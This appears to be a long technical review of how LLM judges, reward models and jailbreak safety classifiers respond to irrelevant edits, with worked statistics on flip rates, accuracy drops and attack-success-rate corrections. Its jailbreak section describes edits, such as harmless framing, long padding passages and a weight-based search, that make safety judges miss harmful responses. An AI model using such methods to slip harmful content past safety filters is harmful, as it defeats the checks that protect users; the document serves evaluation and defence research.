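Suppose 60% of flips are corrupting. If the judge was initially right 60% of the time, its right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to flip. If it was initially right 75% of the time, its wrong verdicts were twice as likely to flip as its right ones. In that case it was responding to some extent to the quality of the objections, but it still became less accurate overall.

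The experiment also challenged every verdict, whether or not it was right. The judge could not detect that the expert and the three reviewers were invented, and deferring to three real reviewers would often be sensible. If people mainly object when a judge has made a mistake, changing the verdict would help more often than it did here. But people appealing moderation decisions, one of the future uses the study discusses, will object whether or not the decision was right.

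Some of the "corrupting" flips may also be defensible, because the judges changed their verdicts more often on items whose labels were less certain. On WildGuard items with two possible verdicts, the claim about three reviewers changed 37.0% of verdicts when the human annotators had disagreed about the label, and 26.6% when they had been unanimous.

### What the direction of flips adds to their number

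With two possible verdicts and a label-preserving edit, the flip rate *F* and the corrupting share *s* together give the change in accuracy:

accuracy drop = *b* − *c* = *F*(2*s* − 1)

If half of the verdicts flip, accuracy falls by 20 points when 70% of the flips are corrupting, stays the same when 50% are, and rises by 20 points when 30% are. In an invented example from *Jagged Judges*, a judge changes four of its five verdicts under pressure. Two of the changes are corrective and two are corrupting, so its accuracy stays at 60%.

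A tester can distinguish responsiveness from initial accuracy by reporting separate flip rates for right and wrong verdicts. In Subramanian's test, Haiku changed about 2% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. A judge that gives way to any objection would change both at similar rates. The gap between the two rates shows whether the flips tended to fix mistakes, but a bias that happened to favor the correct verdicts could also produce that gap, as it may have for Haiku.

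These measures need labels, but the direction of a verdict change can be measured without them. Casu and colleagues found that when a judge changed its verdict after an emotional rewrite, the new verdict went against the rewritten answer 97% of the time. For invented citations, the figure was 89%. A flip rate alone would show that these edits affected the verdicts, but not in which direction.

Without labels, a tester can also record which verdict the judge moved towards. In *Jagged Judges*, the task for HH-RLHF items was to judge how harmful a response was. With two options, 61% of flips were towards the stricter verdict, compared with only 22% of flips on the five-point scale. The direction matters for a live filter because a flip to a stricter verdict can block a harmless response, while a flip to a more lenient one can let a harmful response through. The tester still needs labels to find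 out how many flips were mistakes.

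## Reward models: score stability, ranking accuracy and training for consistency

A reward model gives a numerical score, which almost any edit will change slightly, whereas a judge's verdict on a pair of answers either changes or stays the same. Whether a change in score matters depends on how the developer uses the score.

### The score, the gap and the order

Many reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

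probability that A is better = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result.

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the same prompt, and the tester tries three edits, each applied to both responses:

| Edit | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Probability that A is better |
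|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Blank lines | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Paraphrase | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Typing errors | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 40% |

The blank lines change each score by 1.5, more than either of the other edits, but they are harmless to a developer who only wants the better of the two responses. The paraphrase almost removes the gap between the two scores, and the typing errors reverse their order.

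If an edit moves no score by more than *m*, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2*m*, so their order stays the same if the original gap was larger than 2*m*. But an edit can also move both scores a long way without changing their order.

A shift that affects both responses equally does matter when the developer compares scores across prompts. If the developer keeps every response that scores above 2 as training data, response A qualifies in its original form but not with blank lines added. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on the algorithm. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, sampled four responses to each prompt and subtracted the group's average score from each response's score. This removes any shift that all four share, but not a change in the gaps between their scores.

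In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied ten kinds of edit to labeled pairs and measured how far each of 26 reward models lowered its probability for the labeled winner. This can reveal a weakening preference before it flips. But their statistic is based on the average change, so increases on some pairs cancel decreases on others. It also doesn't detect errors that an edit leaves unchanged, such as when a reward model gives the labeled winner a probability of 10% both before and after.

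### How reWordBench measures robustness

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by editing RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Nine of the 28 types of edit follow fixed templates, such as adding a meaningless web link or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate ordinary noise, including typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

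The tests covered ten of the top models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven score each response, and three are language models that compare the two responses directly.

Wu and colleagues define robustness as consistency: ideally the reward model's scores stay the same, but in practice only their order has to. However, they report the drop in ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the labeled winner higher.

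Some of the drops in accuracy are so large that the choice of metric hardly matters. When the edit added the comment "bad" to correct code and "good" to incorrect code, all ten models lost at least 35 percentage points, and eight ended below 50%. One fell from 96% to 10%. Swapping the answer formats of right and wrong solutions to math problems cut another model's accuracy from 95% to 73%.

The cipher results are harder to interpret because a model must decode the prompt before it can rank the responses. A low score may reflect poor decoding rather than a reaction to something irrelevant. One of the two cipher prompts, as printed in the paper, also says that each letter moves 13 places, when the letters move two.

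When the drop in accuracy is small, measuring accuracy instead of ranking order can leave many flips undetected, because flips from right to wrong offset flips from wrong to right. One model scored 92% both before and after the edit that added quotation marks, so it might have flipped on no pairs or on as many as 16%.

Some of the reported drops in accuracy are negative because accuracy rose after the edit. QRM-Llama3.1-8B, one of the seven scoring models, went from 70% to 91% when the edit added the comment "bad" to both pieces of code. At least a fifth of its verdicts must have changed, so it failed badly by the paper's own definition of robustness, yet it scored better on the reported metric than a model whose verdicts never changed would have.

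The ten noise edits show how this can mislead someone choosing a reward model. Averaging the published results over these edits gives:

| Reward model | Clean accuracy | Edited accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75% | 74% | 1 point |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 81% | 10 points |

Skywork is right more often than QRM on the edited inputs, although QRM's small average drop makes it look far more robust. That drop is small partly because gains on some edits offset losses on others. QRM lost 20 points when lookalike characters replaced ordinary letters but gained about 5 points under each of several kinds of typing error.

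*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts only reversals from right to wrong as instability, so reversals from wrong to right can't cancel them out. This definition excludes every pair that the reward model misjudged at the start.

Measuring the drop in accuracy can also miss changes in the scores. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores a lot but barely affected accuracy. They warn that such changes could destabilise reinforcement learning, so they regard their accuracy results as a lower bound on the harm.

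### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to be more consistent. They used HelpSteer2, a set of responses from open-ended conversations with quality ratings, and had a Llama 3 model paraphrase each response. Training minimised the average of:

(score of original − rating)² + α × (score of original − score of paraphrase)²

The first term rewards correctness by comparing the score with a label, while the second rewards consistency without using one. Only the first term prevents the reward model from giving every response the same score, which would reduce the second term to zero. The weight α was 10 in the main experiments.

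For comparison, they trained another model on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra data, which means comparing both scores with the rating:

(score of original − rating)² + (score of paraphrase − rating)²

The two objectives can lead training to favour different errors. Suppose the rating is 4. One reward model scores the original 4 and the paraphrase 3, and another scores both 3. With the consistency penalty, the first model's loss is 10 and the second's is 1, so training favours the second model, even though both its scores are wrong. With the paraphrases as extra data, the losses are 1 and 2, so training favours the first model, which scores the original correctly.

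The penalty also applies to each response's score separately, so it counts shifts that leave the gap between responses unchanged. A model can also reduce the penalty without ranking responses any better. Halving the spread of its scores, for example, halves the differences between originals and paraphrases but keeps the responses in the same order. The rating term limits how much the model can shrink the spread.

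### Smaller drops and lower accuracy

The table compares a reward model trained in the standard way with the one trained for consistency, on the four parts of the benchmark. "Chat Hard" contains conversations where the responses differ subtly.

| Part | Clean accuracy: standard → consistency | Edited accuracy: standard → consistency | Drop in points: standard → consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
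| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy from clean to edited inputs shrank everywhere, but this can happen because edited accuracy rises or because clean accuracy falls. On Chat, edited accuracy rose by 4.3 points and clean accuracy fell by 3.1, so the loss on clean inputs accounted for about two-fifths of the improvement. On Chat Hard, it accounted for more than half.

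On Safety, the consistency-trained model was less accurate both before and after the edits. Its accuracy dropped less only because its clean accuracy was lower, so choosing a safety reward model by the smallest drop would select the less accurate one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a robustness metric must be paired with a quality metric, and they use edited accuracy. They suggest that Safety did not benefit because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because HelpSteer2 also has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples, as they note, yet edited accuracy on Reasoning rose.

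Whether the trade is worthwhile elsewhere depends on how often the reward model receives inputs like the edited ones. On Chat, the consistency-trained model is more accurate overall if such inputs make up more than about 42% of the total. The threshold is about 35% for Reasoning and 54% for Chat Hard. On Safety, the consistency-trained model is not more accurate at any proportion. These figures assume the benchmark's mix of edits, which includes several that few users would produce.

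The table doesn't prove that the model became more consistent, either. On Chat, the accuracies are compatible with a flip rate from 15% to 28% for the standard model and from 8% to 27% for the model trained for consistency. The flip rate probably fell, since the training penalised differences directly, but the paper doesn't report it.

The training helped with edits other than paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the accuracy drop under those edits shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop under paraphrase barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. Tamber and colleagues later tried a similar penalty and found that it gave limited protection against deliberate attacks on a reward model. The results may differ because their attacks kept searching for an edit that worked, whereas reWordBench's edits are fixed in advance.

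### Whether consistency helps in use

The best evidence for the training comes from tests in which Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to improve a language model's responses. In one test, they generated 64 responses to each prompt and selected the one each reward model scored highest. In another, they trained the language model on responses selected this way. A Llama 3 judge preferred the results from the consistency-trained reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

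This is good evidence that a reward model can be less accurate on RewardBench without being less useful. A reward model choosing among 64 responses has many more chances to overrate one for an irrelevant feature than when it compares the two responses in an ordinary benchmark pair.

The comparison can't show whether consistency or correctness produced the benefit, because training for consistency also made the model more accurate on edited inputs in three of the four parts of reWordBench. Separating the two would require an experiment with reward models that are equally accurate on edited inputs but have different flip rates.

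The same Llama 3 model wrote the training paraphrases and judged the final responses, so the judge was not fully independent of the training. Judges often favour longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on responses of almost equal length. The consistency-trained model won 52% to 58% of the time. Each test had 100 to 250 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points.

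Other training experiments link robustness to results, but they measure robustness against labels. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models to resist several kinds of attack. They counted most attacks as successful if a rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. A judge preferred language models trained with the most heavily hardened reward model, even though that reward model predicted preferences on ordinary validation data slightly worse than the unhardened one.

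Zang and colleagues used each of ten reward models to train two language models, one on clean inputs and one on edited inputs. The more an edit weakened a reward model's preference for the labeled winners, the worse the language model trained on edited inputs did against the one trained on clean inputs, with a rank correlation of −0.881. But because both language models in each comparison were trained with the same reward model, a poor reward model that produced equally bad results in both conditions would look perfectly robust, so this outcome is itself a kind of consistency test.

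### Training for sensitivity as well

A consistency penalty trains a reward model to ignore irrelevant changes but doesn't train it to detect relevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that trains for both.

In Crome, a language model first lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. These rewrites resemble the label-changing edits that test whether a judge notices a flaw. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the pair counts as a tie, even if the answers differ in length or style.

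For a tied pair with a score gap of Δ, the loss is:

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores is zero. Like the penalty that Wu and colleagues used, it depends only on that gap, so it is the same whether two tied answers both score 5 or both score −5. Crome compares two different answers to the same question, whereas Wu and colleagues' penalty compares an answer with its own paraphrase.

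Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data. They had to reconstruct reWordBench because it was not yet public. In one set of results, where Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote the artificial answers, the averages were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Edited accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
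| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 points |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

Crome's accuracy dropped only slightly less than RRM's, but Crome was about 3 points more accurate both before and after the edits. Its clean accuracy on Safety was 83.5%, compared with 76.1% for standard training, whereas consistency training lowered safety accuracy in the study by Wu and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, so their results aren't directly comparable, but Crome's results show that the drop can be reduced without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs.

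Crome is not better at everything. In the same results, RRM was ahead on Chat Hard, 72.0% to 68.8%.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of tied pair, including an answer and its paraphrase. They caution that a paraphrase may change the content, in which case the tie label teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference. All the versions with tied pairs did better than training on the improved and worsened answers alone, but the best version depended on whether the target was clean or edited accuracy. Tied pairs that used unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, while the highest accuracy on reWordBench came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content but keeping the worse answer's style.

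When Crome and RRM each chose from 32 responses, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. As in the earlier comparison, the two models differ in both accuracy and stability, so the result supports Crome's method but doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Stability and accuracy in 2026 benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure both consistency and correctness on the same items. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected sets of four responses in different styles and wrote prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. They phrased every prompt in three ways. A reward model is consistent on an item only if it ranks all four responses in the same order for all three phrasings.

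| Model and method | Accuracy on pairs | Best response chosen from four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained to give scores | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Skywork and Qwen are almost equally accurate, but Skywork is more than three times as consistent. For DeepSeek, scoring responses one at a time is four times as consistent as ranking them together, but it picks the best response much less often.

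Part of this contrast comes from how Zhou and Li count errors. A model that always ranks the right response first but swaps two of the others fails on consistency, even though its top choice is still correct. Their accuracy measures also count tied scores as errors, which penalises models that score responses one at a time and often give the same number. A smaller Qwen model used in this way was right on only 43.8% of pairs, worse than guessing, probably because of ties.

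Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested models that watch a recording of a robot and score its progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. They paraphrased the goal without changing the recording. Their "score crossing rate" is the share of recordings that get a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. They also measured how far each model's average score was from a human-verified one.

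When the paraphrases only replaced words with synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed on fewer recordings than Gemini 3 Flash (5.1% compared with 27.1%) but was off by more on average (1.0 point compared with 0.7).

Claude had a larger average error than Gemini but was better at choosing the best of 20 attempts at a task. The attempts it picked had an average true score of 3.98, compared with 3.69 for Gemini's. Choosing the best attempt depends on scoring it above the others, which average error doesn't measure. A model that scores every attempt exactly one point too low has an average error of 1.0 but still picks the best attempt every time. Claude's better choices therefore don't show that consistency matters more than correctness.

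Accuracy on pairs is a fairer comparison, since it depends only on the order. Across 11 models, the crossing rate correlated at 0.88 with regret, the difference in true score between the best available attempt and the one chosen. The published figures give a correlation of −0.81 for accuracy on pairs. The two predictors also correlate with each other, at −0.89, so 11 models are too few to tell which matters more. Claude and Gemini were about equally accurate on pairs (71.3% and 72.0%), which suggests that stability may help predict regret beyond what accuracy does. But of two reward models built for robots, the slightly less stable one was more accurate on pairs and chose better attempts.

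Jeung and colleagues also trained a small model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases, alongside the usual loss against labels. On the most demanding paraphrases, its crossing rate fell from 20.0% to 5.7% and its average error from 1.02 to 0.37. Consistency and correctness both improved, but the comparison is with the same model before this training, so much of the improvement may come from the labels. RoboReward-4B, an existing reward model trained on labeled robot recordings, already had a crossing rate of 8.6% and an average error of 0.46.

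## Jailbreak evaluation: safety judges and attack success rates

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse to produce. To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers apply it to many harmful requests and have a safety judge decide which of the model's responses are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

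*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate as an estimate of how many responses would count as successes under an ideal criterion. The judge is an often imperfect substitute for that criterion.

### False alarms and misses

A safety judge can flag a harmless response (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). False positives inflate the attack success rate and false negatives deflate it. Let *h* be the share of responses that are really harmful, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it flags:

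reported success rate = *th* + *f*(1 − *h*)

reported rate − true rate = *f*(1 − *h*) − (1 − *t*)*h*

The same judge can therefore overstate the success rate of a weak attack and understate that of a strong one. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. An attack that actually succeeds 5% of the time would have a reported success rate of 14%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would have a reported rate of 74%.

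Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had four judges score the same 596 responses, each labeled by three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses. The others were small chat models from 2024, prompted to act as judges. The published figures imply that 270 responses (45.3%) were harmful and that the judges made the following errors:

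| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 270) | Harmless responses flagged (of 326) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 7 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 223 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 254 | 2 | 3.0% |

The same responses amount to a very successful attack or an almost complete failure, depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the chat models' instructions, which may explain some of the models' misses. Newer judges can do much better. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran five published judging methods on a newer 27-billion-parameter model. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into parts and scores the response on each. It matched the human verdict on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in another.

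The success rate can be nearly right even if many of the verdicts are wrong, because false positives and false negatives can offset each other. In the second dataset, 73 of 330 responses (22%) were successful jailbreaks. One of the weaker methods, from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision (the share of flagged responses that are really harmful) of 64.7%. These figures imply about 30 false positives and 18 false negatives. The method was wrong on 48 responses, but it would have reported a success rate of about 26%, close to the true rate. The errors offset each other by chance, and they might not with a different attack or model.

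### Edits that leave the harm in place

Eiras and colleagues tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, so their published error rates convert into whole numbers of responses. The table shows the results after they added a long harmless passage to each response. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Accuracy | Reported success rate | Verdicts changed |
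|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 → 12 | 11 → 4 | 83% → 84% | 55% → 42% | At least 13 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 14 | 5 → 4 | 70% → 82% | 30% → 40% | At least 12 |
| LLaMA Guard | 2 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 92% → 93% | 54% → 49% | At least 5 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 50 | 6 → 0 | 93% → 50% | 55% → 0% | Exactly 55 |

HarmBench's accuracy rose by one point, although at least 13 of its 100 verdicts changed. It missed six more harmful responses but raised seven fewer false alarms. As many as 33 verdicts could have changed, because some may have flipped in the opposite direction. A tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the added text had no effect, but it lowered the reported success rate by 13 points.

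The one-point rise also depends on the equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. With the same error rates, HarmBench's accuracy would fall by about 9 points if 90% of the responses were harmful, and rise by about 11 if only 10% were.

ShieldGemma looks better on accuracy than on consistency because most of its changed verdicts were corrections. WildGuard classified every response as harmless after the edit, so its verdict changed on exactly the 55 responses it had flagged before. Six of these changes were corrections, but only because WildGuard had stopped flagging anything.

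Restyling also changed verdicts. When the responses were rewritten as stories, HarmBench missed 18 harmful responses instead of 6, and its accuracy fell to 75%. These were real errors, because the people who relabeled the restyled versions almost always confirmed the original labels. For the responses with added text, Eiras and colleagues kept the original labels without having people check them, since the harmful content was still there.

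Gao checked this assumption for similar edits. Two annotators labeled 80 responses whose label a judge had changed from "harmful" to "harmless" after the edit. They agreed that 75 still contained the harmful content, and a review found that the other five did too. In two of those five, the harmless framing had also misled one of the annotators.

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges before any edits and the least accurate after this edit. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) likewise found in *Safer or Luckier?* that judges that agree more with people are not necessarily more robust. They tested 11 judges that compare two responses for safety. In one test, they paired a response with a copy that contained an irrelevant addition, so the correct verdict was a tie. With one kind of polite addition, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the edited copy almost every time.

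The same addition had a smaller effect when the responses came from different models, shifting the share of comparisons that GPT-4 Turbo awarded to the edited model by 15 percentage points. A cue that decides between near-identical responses may matter less when the responses really differ. But a 15-point shift could still change which of two similar models looks safer.

### Which harmful responses the flip rate counts

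Gao measured flips only on harmful responses that the judge had caught before the edit. The edits added four kinds of harmless framing, and a response counted as lost if any of them made the judge change its verdict. Dividing the losses by all 270 harmful responses instead gives a very different picture:

| Judge | Caught before the edits | Lost after at least one edit | Lost, as a share of those caught | Lost, as a share of all harmful responses | Caught every time |
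|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 (97.4%) | 9 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 (64.8%) | 100 | 57.1% | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 (17.4%) | 39 | 83.0% | 14.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 (5.9%) | 16 | 100% | 5.9% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-3B reversed its verdict on every harmful response it had correctly flagged, while Phi-3.5-mini did so on 57% of those it had flagged. As a share of all harmful responses, the flip rate is about 6% for Qwen and 37% for Phi. Qwen looks steadier on this second measure because it had already missed 254 harmful responses and had only 16 correct verdicts to reverse.

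These overall flip rates assume that no missed response becomes a caught one after an edit. Gao did not test this assumption, and it can fail. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, ShieldGemma caught at least 11 more harmful responses after the edit. If the same happened with Qwen, its flip rate could be much higher than 6%.

The last column, strict accuracy on harmful responses, doesn't depend on this assumption. It puts the judges in a sensible order, with Phi far behind the classifier but well ahead of both Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B's 100% loss rate is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only 16 responses, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 100%.

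The classifier's flip rate of 3.4% applies only to these fixed edits. Gao also ran an automated search that used the classifier's internal weights to find text that would change its verdict. The search succeeded on 21 of 30 harmful responses that the classifier had confidently caught. A low flip rate on a fixed list of edits is therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can keep trying, at least if the judge's weights are public. Eiras and colleagues found that even without such a search, the HarmBench classifier missed 94% of harmful responses when the added passage was long enough.

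### Correcting for precision

A common way to correct for false positives is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge flags 50% of responses and 80% of the flagged responses are harmful, the corrected rate is 40%.

This correction removes false positives but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. In the notation above, the result is *th*, the share of all responses that are harmful and flagged. It cannot exceed the true rate *h*, and it equals *h* only if the judge misses no harmful responses.

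Applied to Gao's judges, the correction helps one and hurts three:

| Judge | Reported rate | Corrected for precision | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | 29.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 45.3% |

Gao notes that the correction doesn't account for successful attacks the judge misses, but still recommends that every paper report the corrected rate next to the original. When a judge has more misses than false flags, the corrected rate is further from the true rate than the original. The corrected rate is better described as a lower bound on the true rate, if the judge's precision was measured on comparable responses.

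The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* handles both kinds of error. For attack success rates, it becomes:

estimated true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The formula needs labels for responses the judge cleared as well as those it flagged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close, because the formula then divides by a small number. For the HarmBench classifier, a one-point change in the reported rate moves the estimate by 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, which flags 5.9% of harmful responses and 0.6% of harmless ones, the same change moves the estimate by about 19 points.

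A reported rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer transactions, argues that a 0% rate can't limit the true rate without independent human data. This is right if nobody knows what share of cases the judge catches. If it is known to catch a fifth of them and flags nothing in 1,000 independent responses, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. However, a new jailbreak may produce responses that the judge catches at a different rate than usual.

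### Accuracy on responses that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that safety judges do little better than chance on jailbreak output. The study sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and through four automated attacks. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

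It then tested four judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model when the models received the requests directly. Changing the threshold for flagging a response didn't fix the low accuracy. On the Llama model's responses, JailJudge, another of the four, scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

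These results come from an unusual sample, because people labeled only the responses that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged after screening them all. The study did this to reduce costs, since most attempts fail and labeling thousands of obvious refusals would reveal little.

This selection makes accuracy near 50% much more likely. Suppose a judge classifies 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and flags all 100 plus 100 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 99%. On the 200 flagged responses alone, its accuracy is 50%, because it labeled all of them harmful and only half are. Any judge that agreed with it on those 200 would also score 50%. The judges in the study did not agree perfectly with StrongREJECT, but the more of its false alarms they shared, the closer their accuracy on the selected responses would be to chance.

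Results on other samples are much better. The HarmBench classifier was right on 83% of the unedited responses in the test by Eiras and colleagues. It was right on 90.1% in Gao's test, though Gao used the same data that the classifier's developers had used to validate it. Mu measured 88.3% on a dataset that includes refusals.

Refusals don't explain the whole difference. Mu's other dataset excludes them, and 22% of its responses are harmful. Even JailbreakBench's method classified 85.5% of all its responses correctly, which is better than chance, although a judge that cleared everything would have scored 78%. All the responses in that dataset came from one model, GPT-4o mini, and a judge didn't have to flag them for them to be included.

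Different definitions of harm may also explain some of the disagreement. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. A judge that looks for usable content would treat some of those responses as harmless. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreak papers differ on whether a response counts as a success if it doesn't refuse, makes a substantive attempt or fulfils the harmful request.

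The headline is therefore too broad for all responses to jailbreaks. It is better supported for flagged responses, which matter most to inflated success rates because only they count as successes. In the invented example, the judge is 99% accurate, but half of the successes it reports are false.

### How far false alarms inflate success

People labeled 6,642 responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22%, but the percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also says that fewer responses received the more harmful ratings, which fits the counts. StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was therefore only about 22%.

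False alarms are particularly damaging when an attack makes many attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If a judge has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless response, independently of the others, it will raise at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the study's leading example, this attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the correction for precision.

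The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 71%. The real chance is probably lower, since a request that causes one false alarm is likely to cause more.

The study did not measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it cleared. Even if nearly all of those are refusals, a few harmful ones can matter when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge flags 5% of responses and 22% of those are harmful, or 1.1% of all responses. If just 1% of the cleared responses are also harmful, the true rate is about 2%, nearly twice the corrected rate of 1.1%. The study shows that false alarms inflated the measured success rates of several attacks, but its corrected rates are minimums.

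### Judges that agree on a wrong verdict

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested whether agreement among the judges could replace human labels. Its Judge Concordance score for a response depends on *p*, the share of judges that flag it:

score = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The score is 1 if all the judges agree and 0 if they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores only 0.19. Like a consistency test, the score uses no labels, but it compares several judges on one response instead of one judge on two versions of a response.

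The study averaged the score over the responses to each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A unanimous wrong verdict gets the same score as a unanimous right one, so the score, like consistency, doesn't measure whether the judges are correct.

The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. When three judges were wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. The study's selection of responses may exaggerate this overlap, since StrongREJECT had already misjudged each harmless one, and similar judges were probably more likely than usual to misjudge them too. Even so, a majority vote can't correct errors that most of the judges share.

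As a partial remedy, the study offers a subset of 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Their average accuracy was 70% on this subset, up from 57% on all 100 requests (one caption gives 53%). Some of this gain comes from choosing the requests by judge accuracy, and the subset leaves out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

### Comparing models with the same judge

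A judge's errors would matter less if they affected every model equally. Maple and colleagues rely partly on this idea in a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. Their judge, which combines several models, flagged 11.1% of responses to the plain requests and 18.7% of those to the jailbreaks.

On the human-labeled responses used to calibrate it, the same judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless ones, which is about twice the share it actually flagged. Correcting for both error rates gives an impossible −42% as the true rate of harmful responses. The benchmark used different models and requests from the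 calibration set, and it presumably contains more easy refusals.

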